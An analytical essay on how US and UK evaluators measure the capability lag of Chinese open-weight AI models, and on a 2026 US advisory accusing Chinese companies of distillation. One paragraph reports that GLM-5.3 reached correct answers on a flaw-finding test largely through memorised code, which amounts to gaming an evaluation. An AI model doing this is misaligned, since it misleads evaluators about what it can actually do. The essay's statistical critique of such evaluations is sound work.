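The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which each additional 200 points triples the odds. A lead of *D* points therefore multiplies the odds by 3^(*D*/200).

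OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800 ± 28, where the margins are 95 percent confidence intervals. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time, and on one that DeepSeek V4 solves 10 percent of the time, it would succeed 58 percent of the time. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, so the odds ratio lies between about 10 and 16. The figure of 12 is approximate because it assumes that the odds triple every 200 points, which is a ninefold increase per 400 points. CAISI later rounded this differently, describing its scale as a tenfold increase per 400 points, which would put the ratio at 14.

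DeepSeek V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model that scored 749 ± 46, by only 51 points. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that lead is 54 points, which just includes zero. The errors are probably not independent, because both models were tested on many of the same tasks, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Even a weak correlation of about 0.12 would bring the margin below 51 and exclude zero. CAISI called the two scores "similar" and used GPT-5.4 mini as the American reference for prices, finding DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. That choice is sensible, but DeepSeek V4's lead could also be as large as 105 points, or 1.8 times the odds.

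### How scores become months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits one straight line to the American frontier models and another to the Chinese ones. If the American line is *S* = *a* + *b* × *t*, a Chinese model that comes out at time *t*₁ with a score of *S*₁ has a lag of

*t*₁ − (*S*₁ − *a*)/*b*.

To estimate the lag, CAISI found the date when the line for American models passed the Chinese model's score. It also compared DeepSeek V4 directly with GPT-5, which performed similarly and had come out about eight months earlier.

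The estimate of "about 8 months" has no confidence interval, although the scores do, but the error in DeepSeek V4's score can be roughly converted into months. If GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as DeepSeek V4, lay exactly on the American line, that line rose by 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. A 28-point error in DeepSeek V4's score then equals about half a month. At the slower rate of improvement from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 999 and came out in February 2026, it equals nearly a month. Sampling error in that one score would therefore be enough to turn "8 months" into roughly "7 to 9". Uncertainty in the American line would widen the range further.

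Epoch AI addressed this problem in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, an analysis of its own general index of AI capabilities. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model. It repeated the comparison on many randomly resampled sets of benchmark scores so that the estimated lag would reflect uncertainty in the scores. The weakness of this method is that it counts a statistical tie as catching up. Noisier data make significant differences harder to find, so the lag looks shorter.

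Any lag of this kind describes past progress. "Eight months" means that an American model reached DeepSeek V4's level eight months earlier, and a sudden jump by the newest American model would not change that date. The figure is also not a forecast of when a Chinese model will reach GPT-5.5's level. At the slower of the two rates above, gaining the 460 points needed would take 14 months.

### What the margins leave out

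The ± 28 accounts for the limited number of test results but not for CAISI's choice of tests. A single ability score also assumes that a model is equally strong in every area, which is clearly untrue of DeepSeek V4.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| Moving programs to another language | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
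| Science, multiple choice | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| Science, short answers | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Mathematics (one of three tests) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |

The table leaves out two mathematics tests that both models solved almost entirely. All the ratios are well below 12, partly because each benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard tasks that neither solves. The ratios still show roughly where the American lead lies. The estimated lag would have been shorter if the suite had included more science and mathematics, and longer if it had included more hacking.

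CAISI weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. In the published results for DeepSeek V4, mathematics has three benchmarks while hacking and abstract reasoning have one each, so the hacking benchmark counts as much as all three mathematics benchmarks combined. DeepSeek V4's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on a subset of the benchmark's 285 challenges and used the fitted formula to fill in the rest. This assumes that the formula describes the model well.

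Two of the three benchmarks with the widest gaps, the puzzles and the program translation, use tasks that are not public. This prevents developers from training on the answers, which is a good reason to trust these benchmarks more than public ones, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair. DeepSeek V4 did just as badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI developed from a public platform, so secrecy does not fully explain the gaps.

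The computing budget also affects scores. CAISI allowed up to a million "weighted" tokens for each hacking or translation task, counting output in full and most input at a small fraction. It acknowledges that its scores on the software-fault benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets. Equal budgets make the comparison fair in one sense, but users of a cheap model may let it run for longer.

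### Safeguards and critics

CAISI took two worthwhile precautions. It fixed its overall benchmark suite in advance, so it could not pick the tests on which DeepSeek V4 did badly. It had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek was weak at hacking and software, so it could still have chosen a suite likely to favour American models, but there is no sign that it did. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the multiple-choice science test, which makes a gross error in running the model unlikely. That check is less reassuring for the hacking tasks, where performance also depends on the tools around the model.

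CAISI contrasted its finding of an eight-month lag with DeepSeek's own data, which by CAISI's reading put V4 level with American models only two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The agency and the company therefore disagree by less than the six months CAISI's comparison implies. Developers in general also tend to report higher scores for their models than independent evaluators do. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of such scores and found an average gap of 5 percentage points, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

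The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The article's main evidence is that CAISI's chart shows the American and Chinese lines moving apart, while an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, shows a roughly constant gap. If the lines really diverge, the lag in months must be growing, and "8 months" would be right only for spring 2026.

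Differences in method can explain the disagreement without politics. The two organisations use different benchmarks and may also measure in different units. A rise from 90 to 95 percent on a test more than doubles the odds of success, while a rise from 50 to 55 percent increases them by only about a fifth. An index that averages percentages counts the two rises equally. As models approach the top of a benchmark, a gap can therefore shrink in percentages while it grows in odds. In SPAR's comparison of three metrics, the American lead ranges from 1.4 to 6.8 percent depending on the metric.

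### July's "probably"

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) named the American models it resembled but didn't give a lag in months. It described GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, overall and to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in cyber ability. Those dates imply lags of about six and four months. Naming the matching model is more informative than giving only a number because readers can see what is being compared, though it is harder to put in a headline.

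The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six doesn't show that China was catching up. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 come from different companies, and CAISI changed its tests between the two estimates. The July results don't include abstract reasoning, which was one of DeepSeek V4's weakest areas in May. Removing it would tend to shorten the estimated lag even if no Chinese model had improved.

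CAISI also began to show its uncertainty about the trend lines by adding shaded bands, which it describes as the region of plausible straight-line fits. It rejects at the 95 percent level any line that leaves the band at any point. The band has to be wider than a confidence interval for one date because it must cover the line at every date at once. CAISI still assumes that progress follows a straight line. It fits the lines to frontier models from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, onwards, and counts a model as frontier only if it beats every earlier one from the same country. Both choices are reasonable, but others would give somewhat different lines.

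CAISI hedged its wording more than it had in May. It judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Directive 203 defines "probable" as 55 to 80 percent, but it binds intelligence agencies. CAISI is part of a standards agency and does not define the term. It also hedged one finding in two ways. The summary describes GLM-5.2 as "potentially more robust" against hijacking than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. A later section calls it "probably more robust" than other open models, without limiting the comparison to Chinese ones.

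### NIST's advice on statistics

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has published advice on these problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) recommends that testers use explicit statistical models, which can also estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in results comes from. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, common methods rely on hidden assumptions and conflate different measures of performance. NIST also sought comments until the end of March on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for running benchmarks.

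The February guidance distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is its success rate on the wider class of questions that the test is supposed to represent. Repeat runs on the same questions reduce the error only in benchmark accuracy.

In its July results, CAISI reported a score of 57.2 ± 1.1 percent for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench has 41 tasks with 16 possible achievements, or flags, in each. CAISI does not explain how it calculated the error, but it seems to have treated each flag as a separate observation. The usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), comes to 1.1 points when *n* is about 2,000, and the same *n* also reproduces the published errors of the other three models.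 Running each task three times would give 1,968 flag results.

The flags aren't independent, because a model that takes full control of the program has generally earned the lower-level flags along the way. If only the 41 tasks are independent, and not the flags within them, the standard error could be as large as 7.7 points. An error of 1.1 points may be reasonable for accuracy on the benchmark, but it is far too small for the general ability to exploit flaws.

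The ± in CAISI's May scores marks a 95 percent interval, while the ± in the July table appears to be one standard error, which is about half as wide. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 ± 2.9 percent on the hacking challenges, and the standard error formula gives 2.9 points for that score on 285 tasks.

CAISI did well on disclosure by the standards of the February guidance. It published its formula, its weights and its reasons for choosing the simplest version of the method. The guidance also favours reporting more than one statistical model in some cases, according to a summary by Future Ethics. CAISI has not published estimates of the lag under another formula or another weighting of the domains. It could do so without running new tests, and readers would learn more from those estimates than from a narrower interval around a score.

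### The British estimate

UK AISI measured a similar gap at about the same time, but only in cyber ability. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open-source models "may be only" five to seven months behind (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). The next month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

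AISI ran two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, and looked for closed models that did about as well, instead of fitting trend lines. The evidence came from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and from AISI's cyber ranges, including The Last Ones.

| Open model | Closest closed model, short tasks | Lag | Closest closed model, The Last Ones | Lag |
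|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The two ends of "4 to 7 months" come from two kinds of test on one model, GLM-5.2, and neither has an error margin, so the figure is not a confidence interval. On the cyber range, DeepSeek V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier in its day. That result implies a lag of more than seven months. AISI says it treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but the headline figure does not show that one of the four comparisons fell outside it.

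Matching models in this way also makes the estimated lag move in jumps. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a slightly better or worse result can change an open model's estimated lag by three months. With 70 tasks, the confidence interval around a score near 50 percent is about 12 points either way, so a model could be matched to the wrong release. AISI checked its matches using the full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and the matches stayed the same.

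The comparison with 2025 is harder to assess because AISI has not published the results behind "6 to 10 months", which come from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September that year. If those tests used mainly the short tasks, as AISI's account suggests, the comparable figures for 2026 are 4 and 5 months, and the gap narrowed more than the headline suggests. However, the 2026 figures are based on only two models.

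AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 lagged by five months on its short tasks, while CAISI estimated eight months from its overall score. Different tasks and token limits probably account for much of the difference. AISI's focus on cyber ability doesn't explain the difference well, since cyber was one of the areas where CAISI found DeepSeek V4 weakest. The two agencies agreed closely on GLM-5.2. Using different tasks, both found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. Their agreement is better evidence for a four-month lag than either result would be alone.

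AISI thinks its set-up "likely slightly" underestimates the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The underestimate could be more than slight once price is considered. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so an attacker could run the Chinese model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If even a few percent of those runs succeeded, the attacker would probably get in. AISI gives each model the same number of tokens, which is a fair way to compare the models but doesn't show what an attacker could do with each on the same budget.

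### Kimi K3 and "significantly below"

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that the model performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, which the agencies did not name (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The difference was clearest in the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 managed this on none of the 41 tasks, while the top American models did so on an average of 20. If the tasks were a random sample, none out of 41 would put Kimi K3's true success rate below about 9 percent. But all the tasks involve the engine that runs JavaScript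 in Google's Chrome browser, so the result may not hold for other targets.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the range in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it "is capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems. AISI had used almost the same words about Mythos Preview in April, after that model succeeded in three of ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3 to 45 percent, so this test cannot show that Kimi K3 was less reliable than Mythos Preview had been three months earlier. The average number of steps is more informative. Kimi K3's 17 is close to the 16 averaged in AISI's April results by Opus 4.6, a model five months older.

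A model can thus be "significantly below" the frontier and only about five months behind it. The agencies did not give the lag in months, and they compared Kimi K3 with the newest American models, which had just improved a great deal. In a document with confidence intervals, "significantly" can mean either that the difference is large or that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both are probably true here, but the agencies did not say which they meant.

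The word "preliminary" was justified. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, and the way it hosted the model meant the agencies could run only some of their tests. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone and warned that this made its confidence interval wider. The wider interval accounts for the smaller number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually weak at the one skill ExploitBench tests, which would make the whole interval too low. The agencies had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but they tested Kimi K3 with its safeguards on.

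Even the comparison between the two Chinese models is uncertain. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4 percent two weeks earlier. Chance or a change in the set-up could explain the difference. Kimi K3 leads by 8 points using the newer score and by 11 using the older one. The lead is probably real, because Kimi K3 also did better on The Last Ones.

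### How officials restated the findings

Political leaders have used these evaluations with much less care than the testers. In the official announcement of the September 2025 evaluation, NIST quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, as saying it was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The key findings in the same announcement were more qualified ("almost every benchmark"), and CAISI had found the models close in science and mathematics. Nobody can check the claim "far behind" because it has no unit. The testers' own summary, if anything, understated the gap in software and cyber tasks, giving it as "over 20%" when the full report, as Cybernews quotes it, gave a range of 20 to 80 percent.

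Kimi K3 suggested a smaller American lead. Within hours of its release, the model topped a public ranking of AI coding ability, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the latest developments showed America must not let excessive regulation slow it down. The joint assessment does not contradict Sacks, since it covered hacking and the ranking covered coding. But Lutnick had cited a large American lead as a success for the administration's policy, and Sacks used a small one to defend much the same policy, which suggests that the size of the gap had little effect on their conclusions.

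In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of Chinese AI models. The chairmen wrote that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cyber security. They cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which was five months older. They also cited NIST's description of GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

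If the developer's finding is correct, the lag is about five months instead of six. That difference is small for such a strong sentence, and smaller than the likely error in any of these estimates. NIST's statement compares GLM-5.3 with other open models, not with the closed frontier. The chairmen also present "six months" as a settled assumption, although official estimates in the previous year had ranged from four to ten months, depending on the model and the test. Their warning may still be justified, because an attacker can do a lot of damage with capabilities five months behind the frontier, but that is a reason to worry about the model's absolute capability rather than the gap.

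The press dropped a different qualifier from the British estimate. AISI had warned that its results apply only to cyber ability, but NDTV presented them as evidence that Chinese models in general were catching up. It quoted a technology executive as saying, "What took 10 months now takes four". Those figures are the top of AISI's range for 2025 and the bottom of its range for 2026. The midpoint fell much less, from 8 months to 5.5.

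### Estimates in late 2026

By December the estimates still differed by a factor of two. The lags for CAISI's July assessment are calculated from the release dates of the models it named.

| Source | Published in 2026 | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 and American models, five domains | About 8 months |
| *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* | May | Open and closed models, general index | About 4 months |
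| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |

Newer estimates for GLM-5.3 have not narrowed the range. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks places the model where the closed frontier was six to seven months earlier. The evidence the House chairmen cited for the same model implied a lag of five months, which is below their six-month line, while Epoch AI's estimate is above it.

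Irregular, a testing company, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, code memorised from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Memorised code can contain the answer, so a high score may partly reflect recall. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the gap look smaller or larger than it is.

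Estimates in other units are even harder to reconcile. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". This is a difference in performance, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise. Ranks have the same problem. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September because several American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, with Chinese companies under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on training models on the outputs of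 stronger ones.

AISI's July estimate also predates the two Astra models. In December, AISI reported that they had solved a range that their predecessor never had. The next Chinese model's lag will depend on when American models first reached its level, and the wait for a Chinese equivalent of Astra could be shorter or much longer than four to seven months.

The difference between four and eight months could matter a great deal for policy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. On that reasoning, CAISI's May figure would allow a pause twice as long as Epoch AI's. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none of them seemed to have a clear answer. Without a threshold, officials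 cannot say whether a lead is sufficient, even if they can measure it perfectly.

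## The US advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) on an industrial scale. Distillation would partly explain why Chinese models don't trail American ones by more. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, the FBI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations defend their computer systems. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), makes four kinds of main claim, and only one kind includes a probability word.

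| Kind of claim | Agencies' wording | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Observed activity | Six companies "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" | None |
| Purpose | Distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy | None in the summary, "indicate" in the attribution section |
| Effect | The companies "see significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs | None |
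| State involvement | "Likely with Chinese government awareness" | "Likely" |

"Likely" applies only to the government's awareness. But it opens the sentence in which the agencies accuse the companies of extracting the tokens, so a hurried reader could apply it to the whole accusation.

### What the companies did

The agencies listed the American models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had each drawn on. They also said the companies got access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace, and through premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers.

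An AI company can see much of this in its own records. In February, Anthropic had accused three of the six, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to TechInformed, Anthropic attributed each campaign with high confidence, citing evidence that included IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

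The agencies gave no confidence level in their executive summary or when attributing campaigns to each company, and did not describe their evidence in terms of confidence. The advisory's phrase "millions of exchanges" is also vaguer than the count Anthropic had published seven months earlier. Some of the agencies' material probably came from Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks* reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory includes both episodes. The advisory may therefore not independently confirm these points, though it also covers three more companies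 and several later months.

Some entries in the lists are puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek had released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before most of the twelve existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, in which case the end date is wrong and the list could be right. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that people can use without a transfer station. These slips cast little doubt on whether the campaigns took place, but they are a reason to be careful with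 details that the agencies stated as fact.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. They did not estimate that cost. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so even ten billion tokens would have cost about $100,000, less than 2 percent of the published figure. The criticism makes more sense if "true cost" includes the cost of the research that DeepSeek avoided, which is much harder to estimate. DeepSeek disclosed in its technical report, which the agencies cite for the $5.6 million, that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

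### "The core" and the main reason

In the summary, the agencies presented the claim about purpose as a fact. In the attribution section, they wrote that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns "indicate" that distillation is the core of the companies' model development. The second wording is better because it shows that the claim is an inference and gives the evidence for it. The inference is fairly weak, because scale shows that the companies put a lot of effort into distillation, but not how important it was compared with the rest of their development work.

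DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. This comparison understates their importance, because developers tend to use such data late in training, when a small amount can change a model substantially. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes Shanghai researchers who trained a large Alibaba model further on just 10,750 examples built from OpenAI outputs. Token counts are not enough to determine how much distilled data contributes to a model. That would require training the same model with and without the American outputs and comparing the results.

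The companies also differ too much for one word to describe them all equally well. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek, which had just over 150,000. DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models, but the agencies gave no figures on this.

US officials described distillation's effect on the capability gap differently. In the attribution section, the agencies called distillation an "attempt to bridge" the gap, which describes an aim. The NSA treated the attempt as a success in its announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. It wrote that distillation "enables Chinese AI models to continually close the technology gap", and that the resulting advances strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyber attacks.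 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, was more cautious, saying the campaigns "threaten to close the gap", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). On the day the advisory came out, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). These statements don't contradict each other, because a company that copies could catch up without overtaking, but none of them indicates how much of the gap distillation has closed.

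A US official went further in the November Reuters report, saying that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each seems to have been close to one side of the dispute. They may disagree less than it appears. "Main reason" could mean that distillation accounts for 80 percent of the narrowing, or that it accounts for 30 percent and no other factor accounts for more. The second meaning is compatible with most of what the other two said.

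### What "awareness" asserts

On the scale in Directive 203, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they allowed a 20 to 45 percent chance that the Chinese government did not know about the campaigns. It certainly knew of the accusation by September 2026. Anthropic had published its findings in February, the White House had made similar claims in April, and American officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The agencies presumably meant that Chinese officials knew about the campaigns while they were going on, perhaps from late 2024, but they did not specify a date or which officials.

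In its attribution section, the advisory used "likely" for a different claim, that the government knew the Chinese AI sector had "turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy". An official could know that without having heard of any particular campaign.

Awareness is also a weak form of involvement. A government can know what a company is doing without having ordered it, paid for it or approved it. Failing to stop the company might amount to tolerance, but only if officials knew enough to act in time. Similarly, under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the United Nations' International Law Commission, a private group's conduct generally counts as the state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but not merely because the state knew about it.

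An AI company's records can connect an account to a researcher at DeepSeek, but they can't show whether the Chinese government knew about the distillation. The agencies would need intercepted messages, internal documents or a source in the government to show that. The NSA may have such evidence and good reason to keep it secret. Or the agencies may simply have reasoned that Beijing would know because it watches its large technology companies closely. SecureWorld saw no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and described the government's awareness as an inference. A confidence level would have given readers some idea of how well supported the claim was without exposing a source.

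The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government encourages distillation in general. Reuters found that government documents, including a manufacturing policy that eight agencies published in January 2026, support the technique but contain no instruction to use it on American models. One person familiar with the discussions said that Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. If that is right, the regulator now knows about the practice, and the companies have probably not had clear orders about it.

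A separate Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A military institute is part of the state, so no further evidence is needed to connect its conduct to the government. But the papers and patents don't show what officials knew about Moonshot or Alibaba.

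Some press accounts described Beijing's involvement differently than the agencies had. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* called the practice "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing. The agencies' two sentences on the subject referred to awareness, which is weaker than encouragement, and left open whether Beijing directed the practice. CyberScoop also wrote that the scale of the campaigns showed distillation was critical to China's industrial policy for AI, whereas the agencies had referred to the companies' own model development.

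### A document for defenders

Directive 203 requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate information from judgment. Whether an advisory has to meet that standard is debatable. CISA is not an intelligence agency, and the three agencies said they were publishing the advisory to alert organisations and recommend countermeasures. Someone looking for accounts that run around the clock doesn't need to know how confident the NSA is in its claims about the Chinese government, and a full description of sources could show the Chinese companies how to avoid detection.

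This is a good defence of the technical advice but not of the rest. The advisory also claims that distillation is the "core" of a strategy, that DeepSeek's published costs are misleading and that the Chinese government was probably aware. These claims do not help anyone detect a fraudulent account and matter mainly for policy. CNN reported that Bessent threatened companies with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, if their distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. An official deciding whether to impose such penalties would need to know what the agencies had observed and what they had inferred.

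Defenders also need some measure of uncertainty, because a list of warning signs is much more useful with an estimate of how often each one is wrong. The agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, or move them to weaker models without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer would have no way to know. In an invented example, 100 out of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other accounts. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers, so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

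### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September in a statement translated by the National Law Review (2026). The ministry called the accusation of industrial-scale distillation baseless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. It said that American companies' own reports show that they extensively distill Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. It objected that security agencies were treating the interests of individual companies as national security, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

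The ministry said that the accusation is unfounded and that the practice is normal, but the second claim does not support the first. In the translated statement, it did not address any individual campaign or the claim that the government knew. Its complaint about double standards is partly justified, since the agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate technique. But the agencies objected to how the Chinese companies got access. Downloading a model that its developer offers to everyone is different from using disguised accounts to reach one that its developer does not sell in China.

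China's Foreign Ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to self-reliance, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Their silence is not an admission, and the ministry's defense of them does not show that it directs them.

### Earlier accusations

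The White House made its accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memo by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser. PC Gamer quotes the memo as saying that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The first phrase signals that the claim rests on information that could be wrong or incomplete. Lawfare's quotation starts just after that phrase, so the claim reads as an unqualified statement. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the accused as "China-backed", but entities can be based in China without having its government's backing.

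A State Department cable then asked American diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with other governments. According to TechRadar, the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. In June Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By September the agencies had named six companies and dropped the qualifying phrase "information indicating".

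American agencies use several other phrases to connect conduct to the Chinese state. In August 2025 CISA and its partners issued an advisory on "state-sponsored" hackers, and a year later the NSA (2026) joined a warning about a "China-linked" group.

| Date | Wording | What it asserts about the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "State-sponsored" hackers | It supports them |
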